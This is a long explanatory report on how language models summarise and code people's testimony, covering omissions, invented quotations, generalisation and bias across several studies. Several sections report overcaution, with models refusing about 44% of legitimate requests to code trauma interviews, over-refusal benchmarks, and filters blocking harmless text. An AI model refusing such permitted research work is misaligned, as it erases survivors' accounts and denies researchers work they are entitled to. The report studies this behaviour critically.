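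Other tests confirm that stating race and gender can influence larger models, though these tests measured decisions rather than summaries. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to the same scenarios with and without race and gender stated. For Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models in the life-story study, the average change was 1.34 logits, enough to move a 50% chance of "yes" to about 79%. For OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4.1, it was 3.85 logits, enough to move 50% to about 98%. These averages ignore direction, so many of the changes may cancel out across scenarios, but both models still showed a smaller systematic preference for some groups. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites work by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues in which the wording of career advice differed between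 demographic groups in its hedging, politeness and negative tone.

Three years earlier, *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) tested ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 on coding real interviews, with human experts' codes as the standard. The models' errors varied with the interviewee's characteristics. Such errors do not average out in a large sample, and they can create differences between groups that are not in the interviews.

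*American Life Histories* reports a more favourable result, using more than 1,400 life narratives that writers collected from older Americans in the 1930s. Under certain conditions, models' answers to complex questions about these lives could pass for a human reader's. This is good evidence of general competence, but it doesn't show whether the answers were equally good for Black and white narrators, since a model can match human readers on average and still do worse for a minority of the speakers.

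*Topic-Aware Summarization of Lived Health Care Experiences* (2026), from a team at the University of Pittsburgh, used a fairly large Llama model (70 billion parameters) on 50 recordings in which African American patients, carers and health workers describe their experiences. The model summarised each story by topic, then merged those summaries into one per topic. GPT-4 rated the merged summaries as accurate and free of made-up details, and two human experts who checked four topics mostly agreed.

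However, the raters compared the merged summaries with the model's own earlier summaries and never with the recordings, so they could not see anything the model had lost or changed in the first step. There were also no white storytellers for comparison. Despite the high scores, the experts noted that the model had written in the summary on caregiving that "many participants" stressed compassion and patience, when only one person had.

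## What happens when the account describes violence and trauma?

Two small language models refused an average of 44% of requests when researchers used them to code interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, published by a University of Maryland team in July 2026, calls this narrative erasure, meaning that the system skips, refuses or leaves out parts of an account. The life-story summaries that left out a brother's death and a woman's childhood abuse had the same effect without any refusal.

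### The interviews and the people who coded them

Joseph Richardson, an anthropologist and co-author of the study, interviewed the men between 2013 and 2015. White undergraduates transcribed the recordings, and researchers fluent in African American English reviewed the transcripts. The coders were three Black women, one an undergraduate and two on the research staff. They first read the study's protocol, which focused on high-risk sexual activity, earlier trauma, violence in the community and feelings about retaliation. They could code anything else that seemed important.

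The coders produced 41 initial codes, including "altercations with police" and "lack of praise for those doing good". They merged these into 11 final codes, such as "masculinity", "sexual activity" and "aftermath of violent injury", which were the standard for judging the models.

### How the models coded the interviews

The team ran Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on university servers to protect the men's privacy. The life-story study also used the 8B model. The interviews averaged about 11,500 words, which was too long for the larger model on the available hardware, so the team split the transcripts into pieces of at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly a paragraph each.

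The team split the interviews either by keeping each line from the interviewer with the man's reply or by using embeddings to sort the replies under the protocol's 28 questions. They also gave the smaller model some interviews whole. Across 118 experiments, they varied how they split the interviews, the wording of the request, the role the prompt gave the model and the description of the speakers. Most prompts asked for "themes" because in early tests the word "codes" often led the models to write about slang.

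The models produced far too many codes to read, so the team took the best and worst runs from each model and had software group similar codes into clusters. The model then named each cluster, and these names became its final codes. Two scores compare the machine codes with the human ones:

Percent Captured = final human codes with at least one machine match / all final human codes

Percent Relevant = machine codes that match any human code / all machine codes

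Two codes match if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.6. The team chose that threshold after looking at samples of matches, but nobody checked the matches one by one.

### What the codes captured

The models generated an average of about 3,000 different codes per experiment, and as many as 16,000. They captured 71% of the final human codes on average, but only 10% of the machine codes were relevant. In the table, the figure before each slash is for the initial codes and the figure after it is for the final codes.

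| | Human coders | Best 1B run | Worst 1B run | Best 8B run | Worst 8B run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 35 | 1.45 | 0.16 | 5.75 | 0.63 |
| Number of codes | 41 / 11 | 2,997 / 57 | 184 / 15 | 6,968 / 45 | 690 / 54 |
| Captured | – | 100% / 36% | 27% / 0% | 100% / 36% | 64% / 45% |
| Relevant | – | 9% / 28% | 6.5% / 0% | 13.8% / 28% | 19.7% / 36% |

Both of the best runs initially captured all 11 final human codes, but only four after clustering. Producing more codes tends to raise Percent Captured, because a list of nearly 7,000 will probably contain something close to almost any human code. The worst 8B run started with a tenth as many codes as the best 8B run but finished ahead of it on both scores, so a researcher who chose a set-up by its initial Percent Captured would have chosen the wrong one.

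The low relevance is less bad than it looks, partly because the human coders had read the protocol and the models had not. The team withheld it so that the models would draw themes only from the interviews. A machine code without a human match may also be a real discovery. To check, the team traced 14 such codes from the best runs to their source passages. Of the 8B model's seven codes, three had enough support and four had possible support. Of the 1B model's seven, one had possible support and six did not have enough.

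One supported code, "Racial profiling and police bias", came from the 8B model. The men had talked about unfair trespassing charges and about police behaving differently from one neighbourhood to another, and no final human code covered this. The 1B model produced "Gang Affiliation Codes: Blood Gangs" from passages that were mainly about fights and how the men were injured. The human coders had an initial code for gang involvement, so gangs did come up in the interviews. But attaching a gang to Black men's descriptions of being hurt, when the passages don't support it, is stereotyping. In its worst run, the same model treated the men's way of speaking as a subject, and its final codes included "Get" and "Like".

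### What the models refused

The refusal rate averaged 44% across experiments, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The models left out up to 65% of what some of the men had described.

The most common reason given for refusing was that the men's descriptions of firearm violence were too graphic. In some responses the model declined to "discuss content that promotes or glorifies violence", and in others to "sexualize or objectify survivors of firearm violence". Neither objection fits a request to list the themes of an interview. Most of the prompts made the research purpose clear by telling the model that it was an anthropologist analysing interviews to understand survivors' experiences.

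The models also often refused passages about race and sexual activity, which were central to the original study. They almost always refused passages containing the n-word, although the men were not using it as an insult. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* gives no separate refusal rate for these passages.

The team classified the refusals by searching them for keywords. "Shot" and "gun" counted towards firearms, "black" and "racial" towards race, and "man" and "women" towards gender. A refusal that merely repeated the prompt's phrase "Black men as gun violence survivors" would count towards all three. The classification shows what the refusals mentioned, which may differ from what caused them. Removing one feature at a time, such as the slur, and rerunning the passage would give better evidence of the cause.

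*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) supports the finding about the slur with a test on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs, labelled by at least five members of the relevant community. Chance and Chang asked models whether each slur was reclaimed (used with pride or affection within the group) or derogatory. On posts with the n-word, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the community's majority barely more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.04, and nearly every other system scored below zero. WildGuard, a program built to detect harmful requests, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. Although posts are much shorter than interviews, and mislabelling a word differs from refusing a passage, a model that cannot tell the two uses apart has no good basis for refusing one and accepting the other.

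### Why safety training can cause refusals

Developers train models to refuse by showing them harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model also learns to associate the harmless parts of those requests with refusing. One of its examples asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. Without the criminal intent, it becomes a request about opening an office filing cabinet legally. The paper calls these harmless parts refusal triggers.

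Training of this kind minimises a loss, a number that is high when the model's replies differ from the examples:

loss = α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with answers)

Xue and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 with its safety training undone. It refused 3.6% of the harmless remnants of harmful requests. After training with α = 1, which uses only refusals, it refused all of them. With α = 0.2, which gives most of the weight to ordinary helpful answers, it still refused 71%. When the researchers reworded the remnants to be less like the original requests, the rate fell to 45%.

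A man who describes how someone pulled a gun and shot him uses many of the same words as a person asking how to shoot someone. If refusal triggers work as Xue and colleagues describe, his account resembles the training examples in the features that lead a model to refuse. This is an inference, because they tested short requests, not interviews. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the simpler example of a programmer who asks "How to kill a python process", which contains "how to kill" but is about stopping a program. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds that the refusal statement in the training examples, rather than the accompanying explanation, contributes significantly to false refusals.

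It is hard to stop models from refusing ordinary requests without weakening their protection against harmful ones. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general helpful training examples with 248 made from the phrases that trigger refusals. Refusals on one set of ordinary requests fell from 57% to 21%, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded in one safety test rose from about 1% to 8%.

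Some systems also have guardrails, separate programs that screen text going into or out of a model. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guardrails with human judgement on 500 sentences, some about sex work. The human annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

### How the gap disappears from the results

Refusals are visible in the raw output but not in the final list of codes, because the pipeline pools and clusters codes from thousands of passages, and a refused passage adds none. The best 8B run still ended with dozens of plausible codes, including "Healthcare Access Barriers" and "Faith and Spirituality". A reader of that list can't tell whether a subject is missing because no one raised it or because the model refused to process it.

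The scores do not show the gap either. Across the experiments, the refusal rate had almost no correlation with Percent Captured, Percent Relevant or the number of codes (less than 0.2 in either direction). The team concludes that the captured themes were also present in the passages the models did process. That is reassuring for anyone who only wants a list of broad themes, but much less so for the individual men, because a single match from any of the 21 interviews is enough for a theme to count as captured. If a model refused everything one man said about retaliation, the score would stay the same as long as another man's words produced a match.

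A perfect score can include a poor match. The best 8B run was credited with capturing all 11 human codes, including "sexual activity", a main subject of the original study, but the closest match among its nearly 7,000 codes was "Leisure activities". Either the model produced no code that named sex more directly, or the automatic matching failed to recognise one. The first explanation would fit the refusals.

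A second model is an unreliable check for such gaps. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested models as checkers on pairs of clinical notes. In 293 pairs, one version lacked a fact, and in 202, one version had an added or altered fact. The checkers missed removed facts more often than added or altered ones, even with the best checking method. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which studied models' descriptions of political figures, distinguishes "hard censorship", where the model openly refuses, from "soft censorship", where it answers but leaves out notable elements. In the trauma study, pooling the codes turned open refusals into silent omissions.

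### Telling the model who it is

The team gave the model different identities in the prompts to test whether they improved the codes. Calling it "an African American Studies anthropologist" produced 0.4 percentage points more relevant codes than calling it "a Black anthropologist". Saying that the interviews were about "Black men as gun violence survivors", rather than just "gun violence survivors", raised Percent Captured by one point and made no clear difference to relevance. Both gains were statistically significant but far too small to matter in practice. The way the team split the text had a much larger effect. With the 1B model, keeping questions and answers together raised Percent Captured by 32 points compared with using whole interviews.

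An identity in a prompt changes which words are likely to come next, but it does not give the model the experience an anthropologist would bring to an interview, and it evidently did not prevent the refusals. Explaining the context may not help a small model either. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, GPT-4o's labels moved closer to the community's, but Llama 3.1 8B's changes were wrong more often than right, and least accurate for the n-word.

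### What researchers stand to gain

Human coding took 35 hours in total, about ten times as long as the average machine run. Firearm violence researchers have little money for this work. The Dickey Amendment of 1996 restricted their federal funding for decades. Under President Biden, $25 million became available, but the Trump administration has severely restricted funding again. The 1B model scored nearly as well as the 8B model while using about 6 GB of memory instead of 34 GB, so even a small organisation could afford to run it.

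However, those hours don't include the time needed to set up the system and check its codes. The Maryland team believes this checking quickly cancels out the initial time savings, and advises against using models to code such interviews for now.

A model might also spare people from reading distressing material. Naranjos Velazquez (2024), in *ChatGPT in Research*, proposes using ChatGPT to turn accounts of childhood sexual abuse into variables for statistical analysis, partly so that researchers can keep an emotional distance. The Sexual Violence Research Initiative (SVRI) reports that child protection investigators already use AI to detect abuse images for a similar reason. But if a model refuses to process the most graphic passages, researchers still have to read those themselves.

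### Do newer models still refuse?

Newer models still refuse harmless material, at rates that vary too much between models and tasks to summarise in one figure. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on identical prompts about biological research. Refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that the testers had written to be legitimate and harmless.

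A low refusal rate on one task is weak evidence of a low rate on another. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that false refusals had fallen almost to zero in the Llama 3 series when prompts asked models to take on different social identities, while Gemma 2 9B refused 13% of the time on one task. The trauma study also used models from the Llama 3 series, but found an average refusal rate of 44%. The difference probably comes from the material, though the two studies also used different prompts.

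A filter can also block the text before the model processes it. *EnigmaForge* (2026) gave models puzzles in the form of stories, and a content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through, so it could do the task. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did not have this problem, and no filter blocked GPT-6 Astra. These puzzles are very different from testimony, but they show that a filter can keep a strong model from processing nearly all of a harmless set of texts.

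There is less evidence on sexual violence. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asked models to state their own safety policies. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated policy was to refuse any request that "depicts, describes, or promotes sexual violence in any form", whatever the framing. Taken literally, that rule covers a survivor's statement. But a model may not follow its stated policy, so a researcher would need to test how it responds to such statements.

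The most encouraging results come from *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026), which tested 46 model configurations in April 2026 on 150 invented refugee accounts of what a camp's assistance had failed to provide. Each model had to choose the main need from a fixed list, which included physical safety and discrimination. For 32 configurations, agreement with the human coders was high enough to count as reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.922 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), close to the 0.938 between the two human coders.

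Among the 14 models that Marston and colleagues examined closely, at most 2.1% of replies were unusable for any reason, so refusals must have been rare. But the models varied in how well they recognised discrimination and threats to physical safety. The test was also easier in some ways than analysing trauma interviews. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 14 models, wrote the accounts in answer to a question about unmet needs, and the models coded them using a fixed list, which is easier for models than finding themes. Several of the researchers work for Kobo, which has an interest in the results because it has built AI coding into its data-collection platform.

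### Testimony from other survivors

Researchers have also used models to process large collections of real testimony about extreme violence. In *The Shape of Testimony*, Trainin, Keydar and Pinchevski (2026) used OpenAI's GPT models on 1,668 interviews with Holocaust survivors, 1,000 from the USC Shoah Foundation and 668 from Yale's Fortunoff archive. They tested historians' long-held belief that the Shoah Foundation's interviews were more structured than Yale's and found it correct, though the two collections overlapped considerably.

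The model gave each exchange between interviewer and survivor a short title. Trainin and colleagues then divided every interview into 15 equal parts and had the model name the most common topics in each part across the whole archive. The topics followed the expected order, from childhood through ghettos, hiding and camps to life after the war. The researchers checked how well the topics covered a random sample of 50 testimonies. They report no refusals by the model, although they do not say that they counted them.

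This works for comparing archives but shows little about how the model treats one survivor's account. The prompt allowed only one topic per exchange, so if a survivor spoke of hunger and a sister's death in one answer, the model could record only one of them. None of the most common topics, which include "Survival and Resilience" and "Family Loss", explicitly mentions killing. An earlier paper on the method, *T⁵Score* (2024), advises caution when using models on Holocaust testimonies because the models may misrepresent the stories.

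In a smaller study, *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses*, Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues (2026) compared a model's output directly with interview transcripts. They interviewed 17 Ugandan women recovering from surgery for obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury that often causes constant leaking of urine. They analysed the interviews themselves, then gave the translated transcripts to a secure version of GPT-4o. The model first produced its own codes and then worked from the human codebook.

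Of the 54 human codes, 35 had an equivalent among the model's 39, and the researchers judged the model's summaries to be accurate. Finding codes and writing up the analysis took 2.5 hours with the model and about 15 without it. The study mentions no refusals, although the interviews dealt with stigma, abandonment and despair.

The quotations were much worse. In the model's first analysis, half of the excerpts about the women's experiences were presented as quotations but did not appear in the transcripts. One referred to the woman in the third person, as "the respondent". In the second analysis, two excerpts were paraphrases and another was attributed to the wrong woman.

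The model's most serious omission in Pechilis and colleagues' comparison was one woman's statement that she had asked herself why she didn't kill herself. The model's quotation ended one sentence earlier, where she recalled people telling her that she would never heal and was meant to die.

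## How can an accurate summary still change what a person meant?

A summary can change what a person meant without containing a false statement. The quotation from a Ugandan woman was accurate, but it ended just before she asked herself why she didn't kill herself. A change of wording can have a similar effect. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026), a study of how models describe communities that live across national borders, cites findings that generated text can exoticise or erase a subculture "even when no individual output is factually wrong".

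### "Ableism" becomes "discrimination"

In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (August 2026), Alva Markelius and colleagues at the University of Cambridge compared how a person and a model coded interviews with 31 disabled students. The students had tried a Pepper robot and an Amazon Echo Dot as sources of support at university. A researcher with expertise in disability in education coded their remarks and grouped the codes into themes. The team also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyse the interviews using the same six-phase method, with a prompt that described the study and its participants.

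To see whether the two analyses put the same remarks together, the team calculated adjusted mutual information (AMI). This measure ignores what the themes are called:

AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (larger entropy − expected MI)

MI, or mutual information, measures how much knowing a remark's theme in one analysis helps predict its theme in the other. Expected MI is the amount that random groupings would produce by chance. Entropy measures how widely an analysis spreads the remarks over its themes, and the larger of the two entropies serves as the upper limit. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means identical groupings. The themes scored 0.231, a little under a quarter of the way between the two. The overlap isn't due to chance, because the scores stayed around zero when the team shuffled the model's labels 100,000 times. But there was only one human analysis, so nobody knows how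 well two experts would have agreed. This kind of analysis expects the analyst's own perspective to shape the themes, so two experts might also have scored well below 1.

The team then looked closely at six remarks, the three where the two codes were most similar in meaning and the three where they were least similar. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity of the codes' embeddings. Markelius rated how likely each of the model's codes was to marginalise or misrepresent the student.

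| What the student described | Human code | Model's code | Similarity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry that robots may carry sexism, racism and ableism | Concern over ableism and other biases | Concern about AI bias and discrimination | 0.639 | High |
| Lifelike hand gestures | Body language | Lifelike gestures positively noticed | 0.561 | Low |
| Hand movements that were overwhelming with anxiety | Anxiety could be exacerbated | Excessive hand movement overwhelming for anxious users | 0.538 | High |
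| A robot that listened, and a wish for help with an essay | Sense of being listened to | Robot useful for practical tasks like emailing | 0.085 | High |
| A lifelike robot that cut off the student's questions | Lifelike | Robot interrupts before user finishes speaking | 0.065 | Medium |
| An encouraging tone that broke down the options and eased anxiety | Breaks it down | Robot's encouraging tone soothes anxiety | 0.042 | Medium |

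The model's code for the first remark contains nothing false, but a researcher who searched the model's codes for "ableism" would not find this student. The human code also generalises. It folds sexism and racism into "other biases", so a researcher interested in racism could miss the remark just as easily. But it keeps "ableism", the word that mattered most to this study of disabled people.

This pair of codes had the highest similarity score, but Markelius rated the risk as high. A general word scores well against a specific one because their meanings are related, so the score can't be used to distinguish a synonym from a generalisation. The pair would clear the 0.6 threshold for a match in the trauma study, so an automatic check might have recorded the loss of "ableism" as agreement.

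Researchers also disagree about how to interpret these scores. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal narratives. The rewrites' average similarity to the originals ranged from 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model. Van Nuenen takes this as confirmation that the models changed the style much more than the content. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used the same embedding program on essays that models had edited, but treat shifts in the embeddings as evidence of changed meaning. Somebody has to read the texts to find out which interpretation is right.

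Six codes rated by one person are a small basis for conclusions, and some of the ratings are open to dispute. The student who felt listened to also said it would be great if the robot could help write an essay. The model's code captures that wish and the human code captures the rest, so whether the high risk rating is justified depends on which part mattered more to the student. In the last row, the student said that the robot's manner soothed anxiety, which only the model's code includes. The team also picked these six codes for their extreme scores, so the share rated high risk can't be generalised to the rest of the codes or to other models.

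### From one student to "anxious users"

In the third remark in the table, a student described the robot's hand movements as overwhelming "for someone who has anxiety". The model's code turned this into a statement about "anxious users". Markelius and colleagues object that the code replaces a student's disclosure about their own life with a claim about a group of people, which the student did not make.

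The student's wording is partly the reason for this, and it is also unclear whose anxiety the human code refers to. But the model's code is a broader claim. A robot designer who read it in a list would take it as a finding about anxious people in general and could not tell that it came from one remark.

A cruder case of the same change is the summary of African American health care experiences that attributed a point to "many participants" when only one had made it. Readers can check "many" by counting the participants who made the point, but they can't check "anxious users" that way because it gives no number.

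### From "kicked out" to "emotional strain"

In May 2026, Sylwia Frankowska-Takhari, an accessibility specialist at the publisher Springer Nature, wrote about a small exercise on the blog The Scholarly Kitchen. She pasted passages from two published studies of disabled academics into Microsoft Copilot and asked for the key themes. She then compared three of the original statements with lines from the summary.

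| What the academic said | Copilot's summary |
|---|---|
| They were "kicked out" of a doctoral programme when diagnosed with schizophrenia. | "identity disruption and emotional strain" |
| They had expected a support system, but "you're on your own". | "administrative barriers and the burden of self-advocacy" |
| Academia "presumes that you're able to put in a 60-hour week". | "cultural norms of overwork and inflexibility" |

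In the first pair, the academic described something a university did, but the summary describes how a person felt. It omits the expulsion, so it gives readers no reason to ask whether the university acted fairly. The third pair is much weaker evidence of this change, because "norms of overwork" still places the problem in academia.

Frankowska-Takhari found no factual errors in the summary, but she describes a pattern she calls "moral compression", in which the themes of the testimony remain recognisable while its emotional force and its criticism of institutions weaken.

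Frankowska-Takhari used one prompt, selected the excerpts herself, and had no human summary for comparison. Anyone summarising the key themes of several people's statements has to generalise, and a human editor might also have written "lack of support". Copilot produced one summary for all the passages, so Frankowska-Takhari had to match its lines to particular statements herself. The summary also mentioned systemic barriers, stigma and a lack of institutional support, so it kept some criticism of institutions. The exercise shows what the change looks like, but it can't show how common it is or whether models do it more than people.

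van Nuenen's rewriting experiment provides some numbers. The 300 narratives came from sources such as oral histories and Reddit, and averaged 244 words. When the prompt asked the models to improve a story while preserving its meaning, words and phrases that mark a cause, such as "because" and "as a result", became rarer by about half a standard deviation. Abstract nouns such as "situation" became more common by slightly more than that. People often use "because" to say who or what is responsible for their trouble, so a text that loses it may also lose an accusation. That last step is an inference, since van Nuenen counted words and did not check who blamed whom. Rewriting is also a different task from summarising.

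Words for emotions increased by 14% in the same rewrites. This is compatible with the idea that models remove the feeling from testimony, because a text can gain emotional vocabulary while losing the event that caused the emotion. Replacing "kicked out" with "emotional strain", for example, adds a word for emotion but omits what happened.

### When only one person says it

A summary of many interviews has to favour what many people said. Frankowska-Takhari argues that this works against disabled people, whose experiences of fluctuating illness or discrimination may not form a large cluster in the data. One account can reveal a barrier that is severe but affects few people. A barrier like this, described by one of 31 students, will become a theme only if an analyst decides that it matters despite being rare.

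She did not measure how often models drop rare themes, and the evidence from other studies is mixed. In the trauma study, the larger model's thousands of codes included one about racial profiling by police that was missing from the human coders' final list. Rare themes are more likely to be dropped when software merges a long list of codes into a few themes, because a code that appears once has little weight.

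Themes can also leave out a subject even when every remark about it stays in the data. In the Cambridge study, the human analyst had a theme called "power dynamics", about whether students felt in control. None of the model's five themes, which included "Comparing Interaction Modes" and "Navigating the Robot's Embodied Presence", was about control. The model spread the remarks about power fairly evenly over three of them, so someone who read only the themes would not learn that control was an issue.

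Markelius and colleagues think that models have more trouble with abstract, socially situated themes like this one. They cite a comparison on health care interviews in which models and people agreed on about 80% of themes, but the models did worse where a theme required cultural knowledge or deeper interpretation. Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* that researchers who test models on thematic analysis often report that the models find some or most of the themes that people find, but with less depth, nuance or variety.

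### The hopeful ending

Subbiah and colleagues found that models gave people's life stories "an overly positive framing". In their printed example, Llama 8B merged two episodes from a woman's life. According to the human-written summary, she learned about sex from her friends as a child, which unnerved her and clashed with what her Catholic school taught. Years later she was upset about having to go to a Catholic girls' high school, but ended up enjoying it. In Llama's summary, she "faced challenges in learning about the facts of life" at a Catholic school but "eventually thrived in the supportive environment".

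Her story gives some basis for both halves of that sentence, but not for the link between them. The sentence turns a childhood shock into an obstacle that she overcame. This is a serious problem for psychologists who study redemptive stories, because they will find redemption in the lives of people who never described it.

In van Nuenen's experiment, rewriting by newer models also made phrases such as "looking back" and "I now realize" more common, and descriptions of people acting and perceiving rarer. The narrator of the rewritten story tends to be someone who has already made sense of what happened. A person still going through an illness or an asylum claim may not have done so.

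Models also favour mild, hopeful plots when they invent stories. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes how Rettberg and Wigers used GPT-4o-mini to generate 11,800 stories about people of 236 nationalities. Nearly all the stories had the same plot, in which the main character resolves a minor conflict without violence and then reconnects with a small community. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that generated stories about people without citizenship tend to follow a hero's journey, which leaves little room for the experiences of non-white and irregular migrants. It also cites evidence that crowd-workers, people paid small sums to write stories online, show similar biases, so models may have learned some of these biases from people.

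### Does the training text cause it?

One explanation is that some groups wrote more of the training text than others. Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, cite an examination of C4, a large collection of web text used for training. C4's filters were more likely to exclude documents associated with Black and Hispanic authors, and documents that mentioned sexual orientations. A model trained on the filtered text has fewer examples of how members of these groups describe their own lives.

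Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested whether models portray groups as outsiders do. They recruited 3,200 people, some to answer questions as members of a group and others to imitate a group they did not belong to. The questions included what it is like to be a member of the group in America. Four models from 2023 also answered from each group's perspective, and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 gave a visually impaired person's view on immigration, it mentioned not being able to see the faces of people at the border.

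However, the highest figure, 23 of 24, was for white people, and Black people were not among the groups for which most measures showed the problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that models misrepresent a group when outsiders mention its identity more often than members do. White people seldom write about being white. If they are right, how much a group writes matters less than whether its members mention their identity when they write.

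The answers were also less varied than people's answers for nearly every group, model and measure, which Wang and colleagues call flattening. For instance, the models often described being non-binary as a uniform struggle to have one's pronouns respected, while one non-binary participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter complicated. Wang and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the loss that developers minimise when they train a model to predict text, because they believe it rewards the likelier answer. The mathematics does not support this. Suppose 70% of a group's members would give one answer and 30% another, and the model gives the first answer with probability *q*. The average loss is

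loss = −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

The loss is lowest when *q* is 0.7, so it favours a model that gives the minority's answer 30% of the time. Later training is a more likely cause of the flat answers, and all four models had some. Wang and colleagues suspect it for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose answers were especially flat.

In *TALES* (2025), people from Indian communities marked more than 2,900 misrepresentations in 540 generated stories. The study concludes that missing knowledge does not explain most of them, and that the models probably failed to apply cultural knowledge they already had.

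*Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500,000 short stories written by older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. For stories where one character had power over another, the prompts made the stronger character American, as in "an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need". Characters with a non-US nationality were 61.5 times more likely to be in the weaker position, for example as the patient rather than the doctor, but most of that ratio follows from the design of the prompts.

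In their second and more informative experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano write 1,500 stories for each of 195 countries, with the stronger character always from the country named. When that country was the United States, 1.4% of the stories had a weaker character from abroad. For all other countries together, the figure was about 0.05%, or 151 stories in 291,000. The model therefore added a foreigner in need of help about 27 times as often when the helper was American. They conclude that the bias is centred on the United States, although their count misses characters whose origin is indicated only by a city's name.

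Sympathetic portrayals follow patterns too. *Insidious by Design* (2026), a small exploratory study of four models, found that characters with Black African names usually lived in townships or on the edges of cities, although the models mostly portrayed them kindly. *A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 model-generated personas with human-written descriptions. It found that the models overemphasised race, and it lists "benevolent bias" among the resulting harms.

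All of this evidence is indirect, because the models invented people or spoke as members of a group without a transcript to follow. Stating a person's identity still seems to have some influence when models do have a transcript, since the themes for Black men in the life-story study changed when the prompt stated their race and gender.

### Does training for balanced prose cause it?

Frankowska-Takhari offers a different explanation, that developers train models to write coherent, balanced and professional prose. Van Nuenen's results fit this. Three models from three companies changed all 13 of the main features of style in the same direction, whether the prompt asked them to "improve" the story or just "rewrite" it, so the tendency doesn't depend on the user asking for better prose. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third on average. But the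 companies' models share much of their training text, so we can't tell from their agreement which stage of training is responsible.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o-mini. Essays by people who relied heavily on the model were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. But participants chose how much to use it, and people with no firm opinion may have relied on it more, which would also make heavy users' essays more neutral.

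Their second experiment avoids that problem by using 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had already written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Three models edited the essays. One student had argued that America might not be ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. Across the essays, the models' edits roughly doubled both positive and negative language. The models' style is therefore only partly "balanced", since they can take a neutral position in strongly emotional language.

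A direct test of this explanation would compare a model's summaries of the same testimony before and after instruction training. None of these studies did that. There is good evidence that models share a house style, but it is only plausible that instruction training produces it.

### Dialect and transcription

Many researchers use speech recognition to transcribe interviews, and it can distort what speakers of African American English say before a model summarises anything. *Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) cites a 2020 test in which five leading speech recognition systems all got more words wrong for Black speakers than for white speakers. Current systems may do better.

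Models can also judge speakers by their dialect. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models pairs of texts, one in African American English and one in standard American English, without mentioning anyone's race. The models associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. The experiment tested judgements about speakers, and a model could make such judgements and still interpret the speakers' words correctly.

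The evidence on how well models understand different dialects is weaker. Subbiah and colleagues cite 2023 research by Nicholas Deas and others, which found that models interpret white mainstream English better. But the low scores for white women in the life-story study suggest that dialect explains at most part of the gaps there. The study did not compare the same story told in two varieties of English, which would separate the effect of dialect from the effect of the story.

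In Van Nuenen's experiment, contractions such as "can't" fell most sharply in transcribed oral histories, by more than one standard deviation, and hardly changed in written recollections. This suggests that speech loses more of its features than writing does. The experiment didn't examine African American English, but if models standardise dialect in the same way, they could remove grammar that carries meaning. The invented nurse in New York said, "The guards be stopping me at the door." A summary that says guards stopped her at the door is true, but it leaves out that they keep doing it.

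A project that relied on automatic transcription would also lack the check that researchers fluent in the dialect provided in the trauma study. If the transcript contained errors, a model that summarised it accurately would repeat them.

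## What happens when officials rely on AI summaries of people's accounts?

When an official uses a summary to decide a claim, an omission can deprive the person of protection or care, which is an allocative harm. In Britain, the Home Office (the interior ministry) already uses a model to summarise asylum interviews, and many councils use AI tools to write up social workers' conversations. Their evaluations of these tools have focused on time saved, and none appears to have measured whether the summaries are worse for some racial groups.

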